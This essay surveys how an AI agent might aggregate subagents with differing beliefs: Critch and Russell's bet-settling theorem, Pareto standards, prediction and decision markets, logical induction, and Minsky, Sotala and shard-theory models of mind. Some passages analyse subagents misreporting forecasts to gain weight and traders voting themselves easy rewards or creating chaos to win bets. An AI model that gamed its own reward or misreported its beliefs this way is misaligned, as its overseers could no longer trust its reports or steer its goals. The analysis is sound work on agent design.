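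If both men are this confident, the ordinary Pareto condition requires society to prefer the duel too. But whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. Each man wants the duel only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, so they couldn't both want it if they agreed on the odds. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

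Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in 1997. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) illustrate it in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* with a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. In their example, half the town supports renovating the mall because it expects crowds of tourists to bring business, and the other half because it expects a more pleasant town centre without extra crowds. Everyone knows that half the town will be unhappy with the result. They describe Mongin as holding that people's reasons for a preference matter as well as the preference itself.

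The cake bet is a milder version of the duel. To prefer it to half the cake, Alice must give red a probability above 2/3, and Bob must give green a probability above 2/3. They can't both do so if they have the same beliefs. Alice also expects the bet to hurt Bob more than it helps her. By her beliefs, she gains 7 and he loses 17, because he can expect only 3 instead of 20. Bob thinks the same about her. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this harm an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on another, and they measure it by the beliefs of the person who causes it. (One of the three disagrees with this use of the word.)

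### Other standards for a good policy

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a stricter test for an improvement. Everyone affected must prefer the change, and there must be some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it.

The test is meant to separate betting from sharing risk. In one example, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. If they bet a dollar on it, no shared belief could make both expect to gain, so the bet fails the test. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested in it. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he would invest the million in return for half the profit,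 because he expects to gain $0.8 million on average. This deal passes, since both would also want it if they shared either forecast.

The cake bet fails the test, so it no longer counts as an improvement on a robot's policy of always halving the cake. The bet is still allowed, because it is already Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense and the stricter test can only reduce the number of policies that count as better than it. Under this standard, an agent may shift weight toward the better predictor but doesn't have to.

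An outsider who knows the parties' utilities can apply the test without knowing what they believe. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking two financial firms for one forecast under which both would gain from a deal. But the result can depend on possibilities that nobody takes seriously. Suppose Alice and Bob add a clause to their bet that makes them both rich if the cake is solid gold. Both give this a probability of zero, but the bet now passes because they would both want it if they were sure the cake was gold. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, suggest that the test may also be too narrow for people who don't reason with a single set of probabilities.

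Brunnermeier and colleagues judge an outcome under each party's beliefs and every mixture of them. They call the outcome inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would make someone better off and no one worse off. The alternative can be different for each belief.

The cake bet is inefficient in this sense. Under Alice's belief, for example, it gives her an expected 27 and Bob an expected 3. If the robot instead ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it equally between them, she would still expect 27 and Bob would expect 6.

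This standard often gives no answer. In a variant of the pillow bet, one friend thinks that the pillow is probably poisonous and that destroying it would therefore do some good. The bet is then a net gain by his beliefs but a net loss by the other friend's, so the standard doesn't classify it.

The duel led Gilboa and colleagues to apply the Pareto condition only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. But people can agree on a probability by coincidence. Suppose the cake may be red, green or blue. Alice has learned that it isn't red, and Bob has learned that it isn't blue. Each gives green a 50% chance, so the group must accept 50%, even though between them they know that the cake is green. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the general objection that the restricted condition can force a group to go against what all its members would prefer if they pooled their private information.

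Blume and colleagues prove that if two people in their model give different probabilities to any event, no division that gives something to each can be Pareto-optimal by both their own beliefs and the true probabilities, whatever those are. If everyone is equally patient, a division that is optimal by the true probabilities must keep each person's consumption above some positive level forever. Settling bets violates this condition when one party keeps predicting worse than the others, because that party's share shrinks towards zero.

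But a planner who doesn't know the true probabilities can't just replace the bets with something better. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility give an event probabilities of 60% and 40%. In a free market, each gets 60% of the goods if the outcome they think more likely happens, and 40% if it doesn't. Splitting the goods evenly whatever happens would be better for both people only if the event's true probability is between about 45% and 55%. If it is 60%, a ban on betting hurts the person who gave that probability.

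Blume and colleagues therefore look for restrictions, such as borrowing limits and transaction costs, that would help under a wide range of possible truths. They say they know of no particularly compelling way to judge welfare when beliefs differ, not even the ordinary Pareto standard.

### The case for allowing the bet

Alice and Bob would each expect to be worse off if the cake bet were forbidden. At least one of them is mistaken, but before the robot sees the cake, neither has reason to think the mistake is their own.

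Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending such bets by arguing that people are as entitled to their beliefs as to their tastes, though they don't share this view. They can't imagine anyone using it to defend a pension fund that bets its members' savings on an unusual forecast. Two owners who knowingly agree to a bet are in a different position from people whose fund manager bets for them. The subagents of a trained network are arguably in neither position, because they never agreed to anything.

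Critch wanted Pareto optimality because it makes parties more likely to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get 22 by buying their own robot. Halving the cake gives each of them only 20, so both would leave, while the bet would keep them together. Critch told Filan that if the parties were countries considering a joint AI system, leaving could lead to fights over standards or even war.

In the same interview, from 2020, Critch said he takes the theorem as a description of what follows if people optimize for cooperation, not as a guide to how they should act, and he thinks the result can be unfair. For example, he might agree to appear on a podcast because he believes the recording software protects his privacy. If he is wrong, he bears the loss, even though that mistake was why he agreed. An AI system that followed the theorem would settle a small bet like this at every step for as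 long as it ran.

He thinks that if the work does harm, it will most likely be because someone uses the formula and people sign up on the strength of their own beliefs, some of which are false. He would like institutions that govern AI systems to share information first, so that they start on more equal terms. He also thinks there should be a fairness constraint, but he doesn't know what it should be.

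### When the loser wants new terms

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob would want to halve it, which would give him 20, but Alice would lose 10. Undoing the bet would therefore not benefit them both.

The same is true in general. After any history, the agent is still maximizing a weighted sum, so the rest of its plan is still Pareto-optimal by the parties' updated beliefs, subject to the same caution about weights of zero. The parties therefore can't all gain by changing the plan, and a loser can get better terms only if it has something new to offer or can threaten the others.

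Suppose Bob can stop the robot from handing out any cake until he agrees to a division. If the parties bargain again after seeing a red cake, Nash's solution picks the division that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. Halving the cake gives a product of 20 × 20 = 400, and giving it all to either of them gives zero. The new bargain therefore halves the cake, which implies a weight for Alice between 1/3 and 2/3, instead of the 90% she would have under the original policy. If they can foresee this at the start, they know the bet won't hold, and each expects 20 instead of 27.

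Fresh bargaining makes an even bigger difference over a long series of observations. In the earlier coin example, Alice's weight odds start at 1 to 99, and a flip of heads raises them to about 1 to 85. If the parties bargain again after every flip with the same bargaining power, her odds return to 1 to 99 each time. They can still bet on the next flip, but changes in weight don't accumulate, so a minority can't grow through good forecasts or vanish through bad ones.

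Whether a losing subagent is tempted to break the deal depends on what it still expects. On the frozen lake, the principal that kept hoping for a slip had little reason to leave, while the one whose weight fell to zero had nothing more to gain by cooperating. Stubborn false beliefs can therefore help keep subagents in a deal, at least for a while.

Subagents have no courts to enforce their bets. If a designer has written the weights and the update rule into the agent, the subagents may have no way to renegotiate. But if a subagent can influence what the agent pays attention to or remembers, it may be able to block decisions, much as Bob blocked the cake.

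### Reasons to misreport beliefs

The robot also has to find out what the parties believe, and they may not tell the truth if it asks them. Critch notes that Alice could exaggerate what she would get without a deal so that Bob agrees to give her more weight. The parties might also have a reason to misstate their forecasts.

In the cake example, Alice could gain by misreporting her belief. The starting weights are equal, and Bob honestly reports a 10% chance of red. Alice believes 90% but reports 50%. If the cake is red, her odds rise to 5 to 1 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her odds fall only to 5 to 9, a weight of about 36%, so she gets half. Given her real belief, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27 with an honest report. Bob expects only 18, less than he would get without a bet. If he also reports 50%, their reported beliefs are identical, and the robot halves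 the cake whatever its colour.

Small parties may have less reason to lie. Suppose Alice and Bob have logarithmic utility, so their shares equal their weights, and Bob still reports honestly. If Alice has half the starting weight, she does best to report about 63% instead of her honest 90%. If she has 1% of the weight, her best report is about 89%. Her share after each outcome is her weighted forecast for that outcome divided by the sum of both parties' weighted forecasts. When her weight is small, her report hardly affects that sum, so she gains almost nothing by misreporting.

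An agent that could read its subagents' forecasts directly would not need to ask for them. An agent could also score only the predictions that its subagents use to guide actions, since a false forecast would then lead to worse actions on their behalf.

### Limits on the stakes

Alice and Bob could also agree to a smaller bet. Suppose the robot looks at the cake, carries out the bet with probability $q$, and otherwise cuts the cake in half. At the start, each party expects

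$$27q + 20(1-q) = 20 + 7q .$$

Once they know the colour, but before the robot decides whether to carry out the bet, the loser expects $20(1-q)$ and the winner expects $20+10q$.

If utility rises linearly from no cake to half a cake, and linearly again from half a cake to a whole one, the robot can produce the same figures without randomizing, by giving the loser a fraction $(1-q)/2$ of the cake and the winner the rest.

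| $q$ | Each party expects at the start | Winner's utility | Loser's utility | Loser's slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 21.75 | 22.5 | 15 | 3/8 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 25 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 0.75 | 25.25 | 27.5 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 27 | 30 | 0 | None |

In this example, each unit of utility guaranteed to the loser lowers both parties' initial expected utility by 0.35. No other policy with the same guarantee gives both parties a higher initial expected utility.

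Limiting the bet can also make it easier to keep. If Alice and Bob could each get 22 elsewhere, $q$ has to be at least 2/7 for them to join. If the loser could get 10 by breaking the deal once the colour is known, $q$ can't be more than 1/2. Any value in between gives both of them a reason to join and to stay. Dividing the cake is safer here than using chance, because a loser who has seen the robot decide to carry out the full bet loses nothing by breaking the deal.

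The same method can protect a minority over a long series of bets. Suppose Alice and Bob have logarithmic utility, and Alice starts with 1% of the weight. The robot always divides half its resources at the original 1 to 99, and the other half according to the changing weights. Alice's share of the total then stays between 0.5% and 50.5%, depending on how well she predicts. Unlike the floor of $1/t^2$ on the weights, this reserve doesn't shrink over time. But the policy is no longer ex ante Pareto-optimal, because as long as Alice and Bob disagree about what the robot will see, some other policy looks better to both of them at the start.

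## Minds modelled as markets of traders

Alice and Bob have goals, and they bet because winning gets them more of what they want. Some researchers instead model a mind as a market of traders, which are small programs that stake wealth on predictions or actions. Traders that do well get richer, just as a better predictor gains bargaining weight. Whether the values of such a mind grow or shrink according to how well they predict depends on how traders earn their wealth and on whether it gives them influence over the mind's beliefs, actions or goals.

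### A market that only forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which every trader follows the Kelly rule. As in Blume and Easley's coin-flip market, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities, and wealth moves between traders by Bayes' rule.

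Suppose Alice has $40 and gives rain tomorrow an 80% chance, while Bob has $60 and gives it 30%. A rain contract then costs 50 cents. Under the Kelly rule, Alice spends $24 on contracts that pay if it rains, and Bob spends $24 on contracts that pay if it doesn't. If it rains, Alice ends up with $64 and Bob with $36. If it stays dry, she has $16 and he has $84.

If each trader repeats their forecast for the following day, a rain contract will cost 62 cents after a wet day and 38 cents after a dry one. The market's forecast changes only because money has moved from one trader to the other.

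Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders who started with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who gave it a probability of about two thirds. The market price closely followed the observed frequency, even though no trader ever changed their beliefs.

A trader that starts with little money can still make such a market accurate. The log loss of a series of forecasts is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to what happened, so lower is better. The market's total log loss exceeds any trader's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the fraction of the wealth that the trader started with. For a trader that starts with 1%, this limit is 4.6, which is roughly the log loss the market would add by giving 50% to seven things that the trader knew for certain. The limit doesn't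 grow with the number of rounds, and it holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses.

Many gamblers stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fifth of the recommended amount is the same as following the full rule with a belief that is one fifth one's own and four fifths the market price. If Alice and Bob both did this, Alice would bet as if rain had a 56% chance, and she would finish with $44.80 if it rained or $35.20 if it didn't. In a simulation with 100 such traders, wealth was still spread fairly evenly after 150 rounds. Partly deferring to the price slows traders' losses when they are wrong and their gains when they are right.

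In all these cases, a trader's wealth gives it influence only over the price. A rich trader can change the forecast of rain, but it doesn't decide whether anyone carries an umbrella or whether staying dry matters.

### Logical induction

Bayes' rule explains how to learn from observations, but not how to learn by thinking. Suppose someone wonders whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If it is, this follows from the definition of π, so the laws of probability require her to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that can assign such claims probabilities between 0 and 1 and improve those probabilities over time.

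The algorithm runs an imaginary market in which every mathematical sentence has a share. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems and publishes them day by day.

A trader in this market is a program that reads the prices each day and calculates how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, which means the same thing, then buys the cheaper one and sells the other. The time a trader takes on day $n$ can't grow faster than some fixed power of $n$.

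A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Afterwards, each new share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, one share of each costs 50 cents in total and the pair is worth at least $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this is how the market can give unprovable sentences sensible prices, with the prices of a sentence and its negation adding to $1. But a trader can earn money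 on such sentences only when their prices are inconsistent with one another or with what is already proven. Similarly, Alice's belief in an afterlife neither raised nor lowered her weight, because no observation was evidence for or against it.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run one, which they build from three parts.

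The first part is a market maker, which sets prices after working out how the traders would respond to them. Suppose one trader would buy $10 \times (0.7 - p)$ shares of a sentence at price $p$, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. Another would buy $30 \times (0.3 - p)$. At 40 cents, the first buys three shares and the second sells three, so the market maker picks 40 cents. With many sentences, it raises the price of anything the traders as a group would buy, lowers the price of anything they would sell, and looks for a fixed point, which is a set of prices that this adjustment would leave unchanged. At a fixed point, the traders as a group either don't trade or buy only at $1 and sell only at zero, so they can't make a profit.

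A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a fixed point exists as long as the traders respond smoothly to prices. Without this condition, a trader could buy the sentence "my price is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, leaving the market maker with no suitable price. Because a computer can find only an approximate fixed point, the market maker lets the traders as a group gain up to $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which adds up to no more than $1 over all days.

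The second part gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could make the trader lose more than that. A trader that has made money can also risk its gains. The third part combines an endless list of traders into a single trading firm, which multiplies each one's trades by a fixed weight. The trader at position $k$ on the list, with a budget of $b$ dollars, gets a weight of $2^{-(k+b)}$. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2 in total.

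### How a tiny trader corrects the prices

The twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, has a weight of about one in two million. Suppose sentences of a certain form always turn out to be theorems, and the market sells shares in them for 90 cents the day before each proof appears. If the trader detects this pattern and buys one share a day, it makes 10 cents a day.

The firm as a whole can't gain more than $1, and the other traders together can't lose more than $2 of the firm's money. So the twentieth trader's profit, multiplied by its weight, can't exceed $3, which means the profit itself can't exceed about $6.3 million. If the trader earns 10 cents a day from this mistake in the market, the mistake could last about 63 million days.

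But another trader follows the same pattern and reinvests everything it earns. Its money grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each day, so with the same weight it would reach the limit in about 149 days. The market maker therefore has to raise the price before then. As with the weight odds, a tiny starting weight makes little difference when the stake grows exponentially.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the market eventually assigns each one a probability close to 1 on the day it comes up, even if its proof won't be found until much later. The market also comes to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit of π is a 7, if no fast program can predict such digits. They acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and its guarantees mostly concern the very long run.

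These traders compete only for money, which they can use only to trade. When a trader gets rich, the market's probabilities change, but its goals don't, because the market has none. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. Labelling one trader "kind" and another "cruel" wouldn't change any price. Good forecasts are not tied to any particular value, because the list of traders includes every efficient way of trading, so any strategy that a kind trader could use to get rich is also available to traders with other labels.

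### Traders that bid on decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a similar market to make choices. The agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. The traders are hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward.

The agent holds an auction for every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or its entire wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation. The winner then pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

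Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, which the agent can't predict. A careful hypothesis recommends the certain reward and promises 0.6. Whenever it wins, it pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back. An overconfident hypothesis with a wealth of 2 recommends the digit and promises 0.9. Whenever it wins, it gains 0.1 if the digit is 1 and loses 0.9 if the digit is 0. After two zeros, it usually has less than 0.6 left, so the careful hypothesis starts to win.

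The boastful hypothesis was wrong, but others may be poor because they have never been tested. The agent therefore gives every hypothesis a small allowance. The total allowance each hypothesis receives grows without limit, so the agent never permanently stops testing one that promises more than the agent expects. The agent still spends less and less on these tests, because the total it pays out per round, averaged over all rounds so far, shrinks to zero.

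A hypothesis can wait a very long time for its first test. In one scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the hypothesis at position $i$ on the list receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. If the tenth hypothesis starts with nothing and has to outbid 0.6, it must wait more than $10^{25}$ rounds. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$, which also meets their conditions, it would wait fewer than a thousand. A designer could use such an allowance to get minority hypotheses tested. But the allowance only funds trials, and a hypothesis that keeps delivering less than it promised soon loses the money again.

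Accuracy alone does not give a hypothesis influence in this model. If one option gives a reward of 1/3 and the other 2/3, a hypothesis that recommends the first and promises 1/3 is accurate, but it never wins against one that recommends the second and promises 2/3. In Critch and Russell's theorem, by contrast, equally accurate parties keep their relative weights, whatever they want the agent to do.

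Wealth here buys control over a decision. It can't change what counts as a reward, because the environment sets that.

### Markets that choose a series of actions

Many tasks give a reward only after several steps. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and pick up a coin worth $10. If only the last step is rewarded, the robot won't learn that fetching the key was useful. John Holland's bucket brigade, from the 1980s, addresses this by having each rule that acts pay the rule that acted before it. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces a line of work from Holland to Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

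*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes one version, in which agents bid for ownership of the world. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, takes an action, and collects any reward from it, along with the next owner's payment. In the key-and-door example, the key-fetcher might pay $7 for its turn, the door-opener $8, and the agent that picks up the coin $9. Each makes $1. The key-fetcher earns money without touching the coin, because the door-opener is willing to pay for a world in which the robot has the key.

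An agent with more than 1,000 units of money may create new agents, giving them some starting money and taking a share of their later profits. Earlier versions of the machine also charged every agent a small tax and removed those that ran out of money. Under such a tax, an agent useful only in rare emergencies might run out of money before the first one.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) builds a similar market in which each agent is a language model with its own prompt, a fixed bid and some wealth. An agent gets richer if it earns more from winning than it bids. If it earns less, it eventually goes bankrupt and a new agent replaces it. Over time, the highest bid among the survivors in a given situation approaches the value of the best agent for that situation, even though no part of the system calculates this value directly.

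Agents that get better results don't always get richer. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) discusses a 2020 result by Chang and colleagues about auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. An agent that cares only about the current transaction does best in such an auction by bidding what the turn is worth to it. Suppose a turn is worth $10 to the best agent and $6 to the next best. The best agent wins, pays $6 and keeps $4, so the turn's previous owner receives less than its work was worth. Chang and colleagues avoid this by giving every agent an exact copy. The best agent's copy also bids $10, so the winner pays the full $10 and makes no profit. The robot would then choose its actions well, but no agent would get richer by being more skilled.

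Agents in these markets earn their wealth from reward, and forecasting matters only because it helps them bid sensibly. An agent that predicted the weather perfectly would earn nothing if it couldn't do anything useful with the forecast. However accurate its beliefs were, an agent would lose money if it used its turns for a purpose that the reward ignored.

### Traders that vote on values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has sketched a model in which traders can also buy influence over the agent's goals. They bet on what the agent will observe, bid for control of its actions over a certain number of steps, and vote on which actions to reward and which states of the world to value. They earn money from accurate predictions and from actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on bids, votes and computing time. Traders that do similar calculations can save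 computing time by merging.

In this model, a trader that predicts well can use its profits to change what the agent wants. Ngo expects the agent's values to come to reflect the traders that earn the most. He also expects these traders to vote for values expressed in the concepts they already use for prediction, because this takes less computation. For example, a trader that makes predictions in terms of social status would tend to vote for values about status.

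The voting rule determines how much influence a trader's money buys. If votes have a fixed price, a trader with 1% of the money can buy 1% of the votes. Ngo suggests that extra spending should bring diminishing returns, perhaps through quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes is the square of their number. Under that rule, if a trader with 1% of the money faced one with 99% and both spent everything, the smaller trader would get about 9% of the votes.

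If the traders decide what earns money, a rich trader could vote to reward something easy, collect the reward, and use it to buy more votes. Ngo replies that other traders would notice the easy reward and bid up the price of acting, so the rich trader would need to choose something that only it could do. A critic answers that a trader with most of the money could still keep outbidding the rest, and that the only real protection is to keep giving money to other traders at random. Ngo accepts that the problem can occur and compares it to people who join a cult and then look for evidence that the cult is right.

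Another objection is that a trader in control of the agent's actions could create chaos that only it could predict, and then win bets on the result. Critch and Russell's weights are less vulnerable to this, because each party's likelihood is conditional on the agent's actions. But a party whose goals already guide the agent might still steer it toward observations that the party predicts well.

A trader in Ngo's model can also be rich without having predicted anything. He suggests that inborn human drives, such as the desire for status, work like subsidies to particular traders. A steady enough subsidy could let a value keep its influence despite a poor record of prediction.

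Ngo calls the model a messy toy, and nobody has shown that a mind works this way. In a 2025 essay, he argues for a "scale-free" theory of agency, which would describe a subagent, a person and a company in the same terms. Such a theory would have to explain how small markets combine into larger ones, which his model does not do.

### Whether a market is one agent

If a mind is a market, it may not have a stable set of goals. In *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a system can be impossible to exploit for money without having a single utility function. He thinks a committee of subagents, each able to veto a change, often describes such a system better.

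Wentworth has debated this with Nate Soares of MIRI, using a market for peppers and mushrooms. Alice cares more about peppers, Bob cares more about mushrooms, and one mushroom costs three peppers. An outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses. The prices are the same in both cases, so predicting what the market will do also requires knowing who is rich.

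Soares answers that this is a problem only if you look at the market's total stock of peppers and mushrooms. A market can consistently prefer some ways of dividing goods among its members to others. Wentworth then describes two more offers. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Each offer hurts one of them, so a market that requires both traders to agree refuses both offers, even though accepting both would leave Alice with two extra peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

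According to Soares, sensible people would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. Both could benefit even if side payments were impossible. Suppose the market is about to receive one of two offers, with equal probability. In the first, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar; in the second, Bob gains the million and Alice loses the dollar. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain about half a million dollars. Alice and Bob made the same kind of ex ante agreement about the cake.

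Wentworth replies that the parts of real systems often can't make such agreements. The pancreas and the thalamus, for instance, won't negotiate over energy. Soares concedes that many existing systems miss out on gains for all their parts, but he expects this to be less true of AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

The distribution of wealth in Wentworth's example plays the same role as the weight odds that the agent in Critch and Russell's theorem has to track. An outsider who saw only the agent's current choices might think its preferences had shifted for no reason. If wealth moves only through bets that every trader wanted at the start, the market can still be following a single Pareto-optimal policy. If wealth moves for other reasons, or if the traders pass up gains that they all want, the theorem can't be used to predict how their influence will change.

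### Spending wealth on goals

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot uses a Kelly market to forecast the same coin flips as before, and Alice, the better forecaster, starts with 1% of the money. Once she has as much money as Bob, the market's forecast is halfway between his 60% and her correct 70%.

If the money buys influence only over forecasts, Alice has made the robot more accurate, but her goals still have 1% of the weight. Her goals gain weight only if the robot lets her spend the money on them, for example by buying land or votes. A designer could prevent this by using one currency for bets about facts and another for decisions about goals.

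If Alice spends her winnings on her goals, she can no longer bet that money. By contrast, an agent can act on a bargaining weight at every step without using it up. With a growth advantage of 0.0216 per flip, Alice can spend about 2.1% of her wealth after each flip and still, on average, keep pace with Bob if he spends nothing. If she spends more, she falls behind despite predicting better.

Her advantage also disappears if Bob copies her forecasts, which he can do without adopting her goals. Suppose he starts copying her when they have equal wealth, and from then on she spends 1% of her money after each flip while he spends nothing. After about 457 flips, her wealth is back to 1/99 of his. Bob then owns nearly all the money, but his goals haven't benefited because he has never spent any of it on them.

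## Society-of-mind and shard models, and a small human-caring value

Alice and Bob are separate people, so their disagreement about a cake is unsurprising, but the parts of one mind share senses and at least some memories. If they also share their beliefs, no weight ever moves between them under Critch and Russell's theorem. Theories of mind differ on whether the parts make separate predictions, and several also describe influence shifting for reasons unrelated to prediction.

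### Minsky's society of agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a large collection of simple processes. The book's glossary defines an agent as any part or process of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency as a group of agents considered in terms of what it can accomplish as a unit. A person's agencies may have different goals without the person being aware of them.

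In *3.1 Conflict*, a section of the book, Minsky imagines a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder wants to make a tower taller, and another called Wrecker wants to knock it down. Both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three work under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker can't settle whether the tower is high enough, Play-with-Blocks weakens, and the child may turn to the dolls. If the conflict goes on, Play weakens too, and the child may eat or sleep instead.

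Minsky calls this the principle of non-compromise. The longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the more standing the agent loses among its competitors, until other agents take control (reproduced from the book in Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*). Builder and Wrecker could agree on every fact, including how much noise the tower would make when it fell, and still lose control because they want different things. Eat gains control without having predicted anything. Unlike in bet-settling, where one side of a disagreement gains what the other loses, both sides here lose control to a third agent.

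Minsky applies the same principle to disagreements about facts. *Papert's Principle*, an extract from the book, describes how a child judges which of two quantities is larger. An agent called Tall answers "more" when something is taller, and one called Thin answers "less" when it is thinner. If something is both taller and thinner, Tall and Thin disagree, so the agent that manages them gives no answer and leaves the question to other agencies. This rule does not depend on which of the two has been right more often.

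An agency can gain control through a false belief. Minsky recalls getting sleepy while working on a problem, then imagining that a rival was about to solve it. His anger kept him working for a while, although the rival had never been interested in that kind of problem. He explains that his agency for Work had exploited Anger to stop Sleep. By exploitation he means using another agency without understanding how it works. He thinks this is how agencies usually relate, because it is so hard for them to understand each other. Such agencies wouldn't meet the theorem's condition that the parties know each other's beliefs.

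### Parts that make their own predictions

Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, describes a mind whose parts do make separate predictions. He draws on a neuroscience model in which brain systems send "bids" for actions to the basal ganglia, a region involved in choosing what to do. He imagines someone eating in a restaurant when two velociraptors burst through the window. Until then, the eating system's successful bids have suppressed the threat system. The threat system now sends a much stronger bid, which suppresses the eating system, and the diner runs.

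A bid's strength partly reflects the subsystem's probability that the action is the best one. Separate mechanisms then adjust the bid's weight according to how important the subsystem's concern is in that situation. Sotala compares the result to an expected-utility calculation. His subagents therefore have both forecasts and weights, like the parties in the theorem, but their weights need not depend on how accurate their forecasts are.

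One of his examples is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. As an adult he says yes to every request, because a "protector" subagent still predicts that a refusal will end badly. Suppose this subagent predicts a 50% chance that any refusal will make someone angry, and another part of Eric predicts 5%. If he refused five requests and nobody got angry, the other part's weight relative to the protector's would, under the theorem, grow by a factor of $(0.95/0.5)^5$, or about 25. But Eric never refuses, so he never tests the two forecasts. An agent that followed the theorem might refuse a request just to test them, much as the robot would open a box to see the colour of a cake.

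Sotala thinks people can sometimes re-examine the painful memories behind a protector. If the danger has passed, the protector may relax. It then loses influence because it has changed its belief, not because it kept the belief and lost a bet.

The closest thing to bet-settling in Sotala's account is a model by Daw and colleagues, which he quotes from a review of research on habits. People can choose actions by comparing predicted outcomes, which is slow, or by habit, which is fast. An experienced driver steers by habit while holding a conversation, but if someone steps into the road, the slower, goal-directed system takes over. In Daw and colleagues' model, the brain tracks how uncertain each system's predictions are, and the system with the more accurate predictions in a given situation controls behaviour. Sotala suggests that the brain may similarly give extra weight to bids from the subagents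 that have predicted best in similar situations.

Even this differs from the theorem, in which accurate forecasts about one subject increase a party's weight in every decision. A driver's steering habit may gain control over how she steers, but it doesn't gain influence over her choice of career. Habit and planning may also serve the same goal, in which case moving control from one to the other doesn't change what the person is trying to achieve. According to the review, repetition and stress also shift control toward habit.

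### Shards and the shared world-model

Shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of values as learned influences tied to particular situations, also uses the language of bidding. A shard "bids" for a plan when it makes the brain more likely to carry the plan out. A baby's "juice shard" might bring the memory of juice to mind because doing so has led to plans that ended in juice. By default, shards influence a planner rather than searching for plans themselves. The planner uses the brain's world-model, its general picture of how things work and what each action will lead to.

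Turner guesses that even the most advanced shards won't have private world-models that they can consult largely on their own. He says that he knows little about how advanced shards would behave, and that he mainly wanted to avoid suggesting that the head is full of little people.

If he is right, no weight moves between shards under the theorem. Suppose a child's juice shard favours grabbing a carton and her politeness shard favours asking first. Both rely on the same forecast, that she has an 80% chance of being told off if she grabs it. Whether or not she is told off, neither shard has predicted better than the other.

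One reply to Turner is that human memory may not be unified enough for this. People who are upset remember upsetting things more easily, so the same person may forecast a party differently when anxious than when cheerful. The neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy have proposed that decisions take time partly because memories in separate networks can influence a choice only one at a time. A memory that licking juice tasted sweet could count as a small world-model, separate from the memory of being taught to say "thank you".

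Separate memories don't always produce conflicting forecasts, though. The juice memory supports no prediction about what happens when a child forgets to say "thank you". The theorem requires each party's probability for everything the agent observes, and a narrow shard may not supply most of these probabilities.

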